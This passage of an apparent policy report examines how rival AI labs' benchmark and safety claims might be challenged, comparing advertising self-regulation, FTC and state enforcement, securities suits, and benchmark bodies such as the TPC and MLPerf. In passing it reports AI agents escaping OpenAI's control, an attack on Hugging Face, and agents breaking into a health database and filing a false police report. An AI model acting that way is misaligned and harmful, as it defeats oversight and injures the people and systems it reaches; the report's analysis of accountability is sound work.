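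NAD may have decided that it couldn't afford a constitutional lawsuit against one of its best customers. The episode leaves the ban on promotion in doubt, at least where a company counts published decisions without quoting any of them. It also suggests that AT&T expected ordinary phone customers to care about NAD's decisions if they heard about them. A national television campaign can reach far more people than NAD's press releases, so it may be a stronger punishment for a company that keeps losing, although it has the disadvantage that a competitor writes it.

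### "Save up to 20%"

While AT&T was fighting NAD, Verizon was trying to get T-Mobile to obey. In May 2025, NAD had recommended that T-Mobile drop its claims that customers could save 20% by switching. The comparison included the price of streaming services and other extras, and customers might not save that much on phone service alone. T-Mobile lost most of its appeal in August and promised to comply.

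Verizon soon complained that the revised advertisements sent the same message. In October, NARB recommended further changes, and T-Mobile again promised to comply. It then changed "save 20%" to "save up to 20%" and added the words "By getting built-in benefits they leave out." Verizon called these "superficial, cosmetic tweaks" and asked for another review.

T-Mobile argued that the new claims were "materially different" from the old ones, so NARB should not review them in a compliance proceeding. NARB disagreed and announced on January 22, 2026, that the new wording still didn't make the comparison clear and that T-Mobile had not made a "bona fide attempt" to comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026).

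NARB decided to refer T-Mobile to the FTC. T-Mobile then said it would ask NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence, and NARB seems to have put the referral on hold. By then, eight months had passed since NAD's first decision, and more than three years since NAD first rejected a 20% savings claim by T-Mobile.

T-Mobile was the advertiser in four of the 24 compliance proceedings that NAD closed in 2025, and none of the four ended in a referral, which supports part of AT&T's accusation. NAD did refer four other advertisers after compliance proceedings, including a diaper brand and a maker of hair colour. T-Mobile may have avoided referral because it kept responding and promising to comply, whereas an advertiser that stops replying leaves NAD little choice but to refer it. If so, a company does better by agreeing to comply and changing a few words than by openly refusing.

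Verizon then sued T-Mobile in early February 2026 over savings claims that it called "substantially identical" to those NARB had rejected, and asked for triple damages, Claims Journal (2026) reported. T-Mobile replied that Verizon's own marketing was not very different, according to Android Authority's *T-Mobile speaks out about Verizon's lawsuit against it, but who will win?* (2026). The injunction against the "Save Over $1,000" claim came about eight weeks after Verizon sued. NAD's decisions may have helped Verizon by showing that T-Mobile had ample warning, but the judge's order stopped the campaign.

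Both companies kept taking part in the NAD process. Within about a week of suing, Verizon won a fast-track case over T-Mobile's claim that Verizon customers pay $147 a month for in-flight Wi-Fi (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Modify or Discontinue In-Flight Wi-Fi Claims*, 2026). In March, NARB decided T-Mobile's appeal in the satellite case that AT&T had brought. T-Mobile had refused to take part in one case in 2025, as it had in 2018, but it returned to the process both times.

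### Companies that NAD struggles to reach

T-Mobile was by far the largest company NAD referred in 2025. Most of the others were little-known brands, which fits the earlier pattern. By Goldman's count, about two-thirds of the advertisers NAD referred in 2017 and 2018 had never taken part in a case before.

NAD can do little about such advertisers. The air purifier company Vesync challenged four companies from Shenzhen, China, that sold replacement filters for its machines. NAD referred two of the cases and closed the other two administratively, so it did not rule on any of the claims. A seller loses nothing by ignoring NAD if it has no reputation in the United States and never expects to file a complaint itself.

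The leading AI labs are more like the phone companies, because each would expect to appear before a challenge body many times. They would probably take part and usually promise to comply. But T-Mobile's record suggests that appearing repeatedly before such a body doesn't stop a large company from defending a central marketing message. The claim to have "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is at least as important to OpenAI as the claim of 20% savings is to T-Mobile.

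A lab could also argue more convincingly than T-Mobile that its new claims were different. T-Mobile changed a few words in its claims about the same phone plans. A lab that lost a challenge over one model could withdraw the claim, release a successor weeks later and make the same claim about the new model, with new test results. The lab would have complied fully with the decision, but its rival would have to file a new challenge.

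The ABA group considered temporarily barring companies that disobeyed NARB from filing new challenges, but rejected the idea. This penalty would have affected only companies that use the challenge process regularly, and it would not have required government help. T-Mobile filed four of the challenges that NAD closed in 2025, so a suspension would have put it at some disadvantage.

That penalty would have no effect on a lab that stayed outside the system. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up a challenge body, xAI could decline to join and ignore any complaint against it. The body could publicise the refusal and refer the case, but the referral would matter only if some authority were able and willing to act on it.

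## Which authority could act on a case against an AI lab?

State attorneys general are the most likely to act on a false safety claim by an AI lab. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over such claims, and California followed in November. The FTC, which receives most of NAD's referrals, has mainly pursued smaller companies that used AI as a sales pitch. California also has a law specifically about labs' statements on catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't appear to have sued anyone under it yet.

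### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act on deceptive claims about AI without a new law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Troutman counts 13 cases that the FTC had brought over such claims by August 2026.

The FTC sued Click Profit in March 2025. The company had promised buyers "an automated, AI-powered system" that would earn them thousands of dollars a month in passive income. The FTC alleged that people had paid tens of thousands of dollars for online stores that often earned little or nothing. The AI was mostly incidental, since the promise of income would have been just as false without it.

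The case against Workado was closer to a dispute between AI labs. Workado advertised its tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the tool's model worked well only on academic writing and was right just 53% of the time in independent tests on general text. Under a 2025 settlement, Workado must have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim it makes. The FTC could treat an inflated benchmark score the same way.

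None of the cases Troutman describes involves a leading AI lab or a claim about catastrophic risk. The closest the FTC has come to challenging a safety claim is probably its 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and allegedly exaggerated how well they detect weapons.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered several companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, what they had told users and parents about their products' negative effects. The FTC can demand such information, which a challenge body cannot, and it can do so without accusing anyone of breaking the law, as Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*.

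The FTC would probably ignore most disputes about whether a lab's test was good enough. Christopher Mufarrige, its consumer protection chief, has said it is targeting "fraudsters and other unscrupulous actors", and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that it pursues "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". Those descriptions might fit a lab that invented a result, but not one that ran a debatable test and described it openly. In July 2026 a supplement company agreed to a $4 million judgment in a settlement with the FTC, after advertising a product as clinically proven to make children taller when it didn't have the evidence.

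The FTC usually responds to a company's first deceptive claim with an order rather than a fine. The order typically lasts 20 years, and the company risks a penalty of more than $50,000 each time it violates it. The Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money in 2021, and Troutman reports that the agency now relies more on its own administrative proceedings and on cooperation with state attorneys general.

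### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress created the FTC in 1914 as an independent agency, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of these grounds. Slaughter sued. The Supreme Court has since ruled that the president may remove FTC commissioners, according to Wiley's *Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

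The ruling leaves the FTC's powers over advertising intact, but the commissioners now know they could lose their jobs over a case the president dislikes. Presidents already chose the chair and most of the members, so the agency was never entirely free of politics. But before the ruling, commissioners from the other party could vote against the majority and publish their reasons without risking dismissal.

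The White House could protect a lab it favoured from a well-founded referral, or encourage a weak case against a lab it was fighting with. So if a challenge body relied on the FTC alone, the force of its decisions would depend partly on each lab's relationship with the president.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, fits labs' safety claims much better than advertising law does. Under section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its most advanced models, or about how it manages that risk.

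Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. They can change the framework, but they must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. SB 53 applies whether or not the card counts as advertising, which is a difficult question at NAD and in court.

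The law is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in particular ways, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The law therefore doesn't cover coding scores or most claims about deleted files or leaked documents. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a lab that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations could escape it.

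A false statement is also excused if the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The exception covers only statements, so a lab that fails to follow its own framework can't use it as a defence.

California (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue, so a rival can send the attorney general a complaint but can't bring the case itself. The maximum fine per violation is about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation, which Florida puts at more than $850 billion, so a lab would probably worry more about the publicity and the investigation than about the fine.

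### SB 53's first year

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

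OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model could not do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action seems to have followed.

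A challenge body could have handled much of this dispute. It would have had to decide what a public document meant, as NAD does in most of its cases, and then ask OpenAI for its evidence. The attorney general could have used the decision when considering whether to sue.

SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state, but California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024.

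Critics had warned that the state would struggle to detect violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers, the press and suspicion. Complaints from rivals could also help, particularly if a neutral body had already examined them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts labs to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the labs report. They call the law a "critical first step" but say California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and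 another works for the state office that receives the labs' reports, so they know the system well but are not independent of it.

From January 1, 2027, the state must publish annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These will provide the first official figures, but they will be anonymised, so they may not show which lab made a false claim.

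### Lawsuits under older state laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

Much of the complaint concerns dangerous conduct, but it also accuses OpenAI of making false safety claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

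The Unfair Competition Law suits such a case better than SB 53 in several ways. It isn't limited to catastrophic risk, and a company can be liable for a misleading statement made in good faith. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a widely repeated claim as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

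Even an attorney general can have trouble getting a lab's records. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta's complaint against the company says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

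Florida's lawsuit extends further into ordinary marketing. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman personally of deceiving users about ChatGPT's safety and reliability. It quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on data science tasks, so a state has already put a test-based capability claim before a court.

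Florida's evidence does little to address that claim. The complaint cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors, and strange statements from a collection of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Neither shows how well the agent does data science. The state's stronger allegations concern suicides, violence and children's use of the product. Its capability examples mainly support a broader accusation that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT.

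Both states acted after people or companies had suffered visible harm. Attorneys general are usually elected and have limited staff, so they would probably ignore a rival's complaint about a two-point lead on a coding test. They might also ignore a complaint about a badly designed test for sabotage until something went wrong.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's SB 53, but gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. According to Pao and colleagues, labs must also give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the Act bans materially false or misleading statements in what they report. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, the announced penalties were up to $1 million for a first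 violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

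The Commission can fine a lab for giving it incorrect or misleading information. That rule doesn't cover public statements, so an exaggerated launch page would matter mainly as a clue that the lab had broken some other duty. Companies that build products on a lab's model have a right to file a formal complaint with the Commission, but a rival lab normally has that right only if it also builds on the model.

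### Investors

Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as a company must before it sells shares to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or omits a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, so they could be far larger than any fine under SB 53. A loss of $10 a share on 100 million shares would be $1 billion.

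Investors can also sue over system cards, interviews and launch pages if these misled the market, but they have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can bring its own cases, and has already acted against companies that exaggerated their AI to investors.

A lawsuit over driverless cars suggests how a court would treat technical claims. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court allowed key parts of the case to proceed. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. The court thought investors would take the first phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. An engineering standard defined "Level 4", so the court could compare that claim with the facts. It also compared Cruise's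 public account of the accident with what the company had to tell regulators.

A lab's statement that its model is below a defined danger threshold is more like calling a car "Level 4" than calling it "fully driverless". The risk summaries that labs now send to California could become evidence, as Cruise's reports to regulators did.

In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab that told investors the risk of catastrophe was "low" could therefore be liable if it hid serious doubts among its own researchers. Securities law is one of the few legal ways to challenge such a claim, which rivals can hardly contest.

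But investors sue over lost money, usually after the share price has fallen. They have little reason to contest a false safety claim that nobody has discovered, or one that makes the company more valuable. Pao and colleagues report that Cornerstone Research identified only 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, and that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. Frank warnings also help protect companies under securities law. Anthropic warned in its amended filing of November 10 that a catastrophic incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, so an investor would struggle to argue later that the company had concealed the danger.

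### The lawsuit of November 12

Two days later, four nonprofits used that warning against Anthropic in a lawsuit. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, hoping to block the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

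The suit mainly alleges dangerous conduct rather than false statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' leaders on the risk of human extinction and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It then describes cases in which AI agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

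The nonprofits will have to show that they themselves lost money or property, as California requires of private plaintiffs under this law. If they win, the decision will do little to make labs' claims more accurate, because a lab could describe every risk correctly and still lose. It could also make labs less candid, since plaintiffs might cite any warning a lab publishes in a later complaint.

### Which claims have an authority behind them

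| Kind of claim | Authority most likely to act | When it would probably act |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative capability | FTC | The lab invented its evidence |
| Absolute capability score | FTC, or investors in a lab that sells shares | The score was badly wrong and people lost money |
| Safety test result | State attorneys general | An incident contradicted the result |
| Kept commitments | California's attorney general, joined by New York's in 2027 | Documents or a whistleblower revealed a breach |
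| Predictions and opinions about risk | Investors, or California's attorney general | The lab hid facts that undermined its opinion |

Enforcement is most credible against a lab's claims that it kept its commitments. SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own framework, and California has already sued OpenAI over assurances about its safeguards. Enforcement is next most credible against claims about safety test results, but an attorney general would probably need an incident or a serious public risk before spending much time on such a case.

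SB 53 also covers predictions about catastrophic risk, but a lab with a reasonable basis for its opinion would not be liable. Public enforcement is weakest for capability claims. The FTC can act on them but appears to have little interest in disputes between large companies that can afford their own lawyers.

Rivals are more likely to challenge benchmark scores than broken safety commitments, but government is more likely to act on the commitments. A lab that disputes a competitor's scores can expect little help from government, though it can sue for itself. A referral over broken safety commitments could lead to an investigation, but rivals seldom have the evidence to start a case.

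## Have rivals policed technical claims in other industries?

Companies in at least three industries have set up ways to contest each other's technical claims. Makers of servers and databases can challenge each other's published speed scores, and makers of AI hardware inspect each other's code before anyone publishes a score. Drug companies in Britain can complain about each other's promotion, but they seldom do. Most complaints that go forward come from people who say they are health professionals.

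### Speed tests for servers and databases

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a nonprofit whose members make computer hardware and software. In 2009, they included IBM and Oracle. The TPC writes benchmarks that measure how much work a database system can do in a given time and, in many cases, what that performance costs. A company must follow the TPC's rules to advertise a score under the TPC name.

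The first check is an audit before publication. For its larger benchmarks, TPC (2024) requires an auditor to certify that the company ran the test properly. Auditors normally have to pass an exam and serve an apprenticeship, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

The company must also file a full disclosure report with its code, settings and enough detail for another member to recreate the result. Rivals may copy the tuning for their own TPC tests, so they have good reason to read the report closely. They have 60 days to challenge the result.

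The company gets seven days to answer a challenge. If its answer doesn't satisfy the challenger, a board of representatives from seven members hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and then the whole membership votes. A result can be struck out if, among other grounds, rule violations changed the performance or price-performance figure by more than 2%. If a result is struck out, the company has to stop advertising it. Withdrawing a result early doesn't end the review, whereas NAD won't open a case if the advertiser has already dropped the claim for good.

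One of the TPC's rules would suit AI labs particularly well. A company that tests another company's product without permission has to wait 60 days before publicising the score. During that time, members can object that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best result. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have asked why Anthropic reported less than half the AutomationBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol that Meta did. But AI labs would need a shorter wait, because 60 days is most of the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

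The TPC has withdrawn at least one well-known result. In February 2000 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, promoted a record score of 227,079 transactions per minute at the launch of Windows 2000. The TPC removed the score as "noncompliant" in July (Webster, 2000, *TPC benchmarking group withdraws Microsoft SQL rating*), after Microsoft had used it for five months. IBM published a score twice as high that same week, so the correction came when the record was about to be beaten anyway.

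### The fine against Oracle

The TPC acted faster against Oracle in 2009. On August 27, Oracle began advertising in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than an IBM system with a published TPC score. Oracle's database would run on servers made by Sun Microsystems, and Oracle promised to announce its own score on October 14.

IBM complained about an Oracle advertisement, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) found that Oracle had no official result to support the advertisement's claim. The TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) reports that the council ordered Oracle to stop running the advertisement in print and online, and announced a reprimand and a fine on September 29. The fine was US$10,000, according to CIO's *Oracle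 fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*; the iTnews headline gives the amount in Australian dollars.

The dispute took 33 days, about a third as long as a full Standard case at NAD can take. It was quick because the TPC didn't have to work out which system was faster. Its administrator, Michael Majdalany, said Oracle could use TPC numbers once it had submitted an audited result, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009). The FTC's reasonable-basis rule similarly requires companies to have evidence before they make a claim.

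The $10,000 fine was trivial for Oracle, so the main penalty was the publicity. Majdalany said the TPC had fined Oracle before but had never made a violation public, according to eWEEK's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*. The TPC rarely issues fines. Slashdot reported that the previous one was $5,000 against Microsoft in 2005.

In 2012 IBM complained to NAD about an Oracle advertisement that promised a server "5x Faster Than IBM … Or you win $10,000,000", and Oracle dropped the claim, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim* (2012). In another case, a NARB panel rejected Oracle's claim that a European retailer's new system ran "20x faster". On its own website, Oracle said the system was "up to" 20 times faster at one task and had a smaller advantage at others, according to BBB National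 Programs' *NARB Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims*.

Neither claim seems to have used a TPC score. One was framed as a contest, and the other relied on a single customer's experience. If a body policed only standard tests, AI labs could avoid it in the same way by advertising results from their internal tests.

Companies can also cite a well-known benchmark without following its rules. In June 2020 Nvidia claimed that its new system had run a TPC big-data test 37 times faster than the previous record holder. The following January, the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and failing to submit official results, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results. The TPC could object because it owns the test's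 name, but it did so seven months after Nvidia made the claim.

### Checking AI hardware before publication

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that mainly measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry association, manages it. A company that submits a score must let its competitors inspect it before it becomes public.

Submitters to MLPerf hand in their code, a description of the system and the logs from their runs. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the training tests, says that a submission must include everything needed to reproduce the runs. MLCommons' review rules then let each submitter see every other submitter's results and code, and require each to review at least one other submission. For these reviews, MLCommons pairs companies that submitted similar numbers of results.

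A reviewer who finds a problem files a written objection that cites the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If relevant, it also cites the matching lines of the reference implementation, MLCommons' own version of the test. Reviewers have a week to object, and the reviewer's company and the company under review are expected to try to settle the dispute between themselves. Under the rules, reviewers should not "litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors".

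A committee of submitters and MLCommons officials discusses the remaining objections. If it can't reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", each submitting company gets one vote, even on its own result. Officials break ties, or a random number generator does if no official is able and willing. The committee can waive an error that changes performance by less than 2% in total. Otherwise the company has to fix the error, withdraw the result or move it to the "open" division, where results don't have to be comparable.

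MLCommons lets companies vote on their own submissions because their competitors are voting too. This works less well in a small group. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only voters, any two could outvote the third, so a lab accused of an error would need only one ally to defeat the challenge.

The training tests also let a submitter rerun its own code with a competitor's settings, a practice that *MLPerf HPC* (2021) calls "hyperparameter borrowing". This reduces the advantage a company gets from finding better settings, so the final scores depend more on the hardware. MLPerf has gone further with phones. According to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), auditors reset each phone to its factory state, ran the test themselves and accepted the company's score only if theirs was within 5% of it.

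The 2022 schedule allowed 26 days from submission to publication, about a third of the time between GPT-6 Astra's launch and its successor's. But MLCommons plans only two rounds a year for each of its main sets of tests, while AI labs launch models whenever they are ready. A lab that launched a model between rounds would have to publish its score late or mark it as unchecked.

MLPerf lets a company publish a score without review if it labels the score "unverified", according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. Anyone can report a misleading use of a score, and the company has three business days after MLCommons notifies it to take down the misleading material. MLCommons can also name the company publicly, bar it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

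There appears to be no public count of scores that companies have corrected or withdrawn. MLCommons keeps the committee's decisions confidential and eventually deletes the private copy of the submissions. The confidentiality protects companies from embarrassment over honest mistakes and probably makes them more willing to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many errors the reviewers catch.

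After publication, any MLCommons member can still object to an error in a result if fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%. An investigator with no conflict of interest then looks into the objections that pass an initial screening.

### Complaints about medicines in Britain

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) enforces the code of conduct of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug makers' trade association. Anyone can complain to the PMCPA about how a company promotes a medicine, but a drug company must try to talk to a competitor before filing a complaint against it.

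According to PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue*, a company that intends to complain about another must tell it so and offer talks between senior staff. The PMCPA accepts the complaint only if the other company refuses or the talks fail. The complaint can raise only issues that the companies have already discussed, according to PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints*. Australia's drug industry has similar rules, and Medicines Australia's *Intercompany Dialogue Standards* (2024) warns companies not to use complaints to distract a competitor from its business.

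Talks can fix a misleading claim quickly and cheaply, but they happen in private, so doctors who relied on the claim may never hear that it was wrong. A promise made in talks is also weaker than one made to the PMCPA. The code doesn't cover promises between companies, although breaking one can justify a formal complaint, according to PMCPA's *Compliance with intercompany undertakings*.

Few disputes between companies get past this stage. The table shows who made the complaints that the PMCPA took forward.

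| Who complained | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 68 | 83 | 61 |
| Other drug companies | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Companies reporting themselves | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Members of the public | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Current or former staff and contractors | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Other or not specified | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 130 | 119 | 100 |

Other drug companies brought only 16 of the 349 cases, or about 5%, and companies reported themselves 17 times. By contrast, competitors started 74% of the cases NAD closed in 2025.

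Rivals may be more active than these figures suggest. The PMCPA classifies complainants by how they describe themselves, and it did not verify 189 of the 212 who said they were health professionals. Some of those 189 could work for a competitor that wants to avoid both the talks and the risk of retaliation. There is no direct evidence of this, but being able to complain anonymously would make it easy to do.

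At the PMCPA, the complainant has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, whereas at NAD the advertiser has to prove its claim. The PMCPA does not investigate cases itself, but it usually expects the accused company to provide the references behind its claims, according to PMCPA's *Responding to a complaint*. The PMCPA found at least one breach in 69 of the 119 cases from 2024, or 58%. That is lower than the share of competitor challenges that lead to changes at NAD, although the two bodies hear different kinds of complaint.

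A company that breaks the code must stop the activity, promise to avoid similar breaches and pay a charge. For the most serious breaches, the PMCPA advertises the case in the medical press, partly at the company's expense. An appeal board with mostly independent members can order an audit, a corrective statement or a public reprimand. It can also report the company to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel the company. If a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's authority, the complaint goes to Britain's medicines regulator.

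The appeal board rarely uses these powers. It reported a company to the ABPI's board in one of the 475 cases that began between 2021 and 2024, according to the PMCPA's annual reports for 2024 and 2025. Cases have also been slow. The PMCPA started 2025 with 155 open complaints and ended it with 81, after hiring more staff and changing its procedures. In August 2026 it began a public consultation on further changes.

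### How the systems compare with NAD

| | NAD | TPC | MLPerf | PMCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone, usually for a fee | Members | Submitters before publication, members afterwards | Anyone, but drug companies must first offer talks |
| What a rival can see | The advertiser's evidence, with only a summary of confidential parts | The full disclosure report | All submitted code and results | The published case report, with the company's response |
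| When the check happens | After publication | Audit before, challenges after | Mainly before | After publication |
| Who decides | NAD's staff, then an outside panel | The members | The submitters | PMCPA staff, then a mostly independent board |
| Strongest sanction | Referral to government | Expulsion | Ban on future submissions | Expulsion from the trade association |

The main difference from NAD is that TPC and MLPerf require companies to disclose their evidence to get an official score, so rivals can read the code and look for weaknesses. At NAD, an advertiser can keep its evidence private until someone complains, so a challenger has to guess where the weakness is. For public benchmarks, an AI lab could disclose its harness, settings and question-by-question results, as TPC and MLPerf companies do.

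The TPC and MLCommons also rely less on government than NAD does. Each owns a name that companies want to use in advertising and can set conditions for using it. A similar body for AI labs could deny its label to a lab that refused to disclose its tests. The label would be worth little until customers asked for it, and the leading labs can already sell their models without one.

The PMCPA's record suggests that rivals are not enough by themselves to police companies' claims. Doctors see drug promotion every day and, unlike rivals, don't have to worry about a counter-complaint. The closest equivalents to doctors for AI are probably independent testers and large customers, who can notice when a model doesn't behave as the lab claimed.

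### What if nobody agrees on the measurement?

An obvious objection to comparing these cases with AI labs is that the computer companies had agreed on what to measure. An MLPerf reviewer can point to a line of code and the rule it breaks, but nobody can use that method to challenge Anthropic's assessment that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophic harm.

But competitors had to create those agreed measurements, and then keep fixing them. TPC benchmarks factor in a system's price, so vendors found ways to make their systems look cheaper. Their quoted prices included special low-cost terminals and "large systems" discounts of 40% to 50% that ordinary customers could seldom get, according to IT Jungle (2004). TPC members eventually cracked down on these practices. AI labs could develop shared tests in the same way for narrow questions, such as how often a model follows malicious instructions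 hidden in a web page.

Those tests would become unreliable sooner than the TPC's, because models can memorise the questions. MLCommons' planning schedule allows about 28 weeks to add a new benchmark, which would probably be too slow for AI labs. The labs would need a supply of new questions, and an outside party would have to keep them secret.

MLPerf also accepts results that don't fit its standard test. In its open division, companies can use almost any model or method if they document how they departed from the standard, according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019). A lab could publish an unusual safety test on the same terms. Readers couldn't rank the results against other labs' results, but they would know what the lab had done.

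A complaints system can work without a single agreed score, as it does in medicine. The PMCPA hears complaints about many kinds of claims and activities and decides whether each one breaks the code. It can rely on medicine's long-established methods for clinical trials and on the official summary of each drug's properties. AI lacks equivalents, and researchers have no comparable consensus on how to show that a model won't sabotage its developers' work.

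Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to check AI labs than chip makers. A chip maker can show its rivals how it ran a benchmark without revealing how it designed the chip, but AI labs have good reason to keep their tests of dangerous abilities secret. Competitors could therefore review coding scores and many jailbreak tests, but not the tests behind the most serious safety claims.

TPC auditors and MLPerf reviewers mainly check that a company ran the test by the rules. They assume the test is worth running, so even a perfect review of this kind wouldn't establish that it is. Server buyers can accept this because they can try a server on their own data before paying. A lab's safety test can't be checked that way, because nobody can cause a catastrophe to see whether the test would have predicted it.

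## How would a challenge body for AI labs have to be built?

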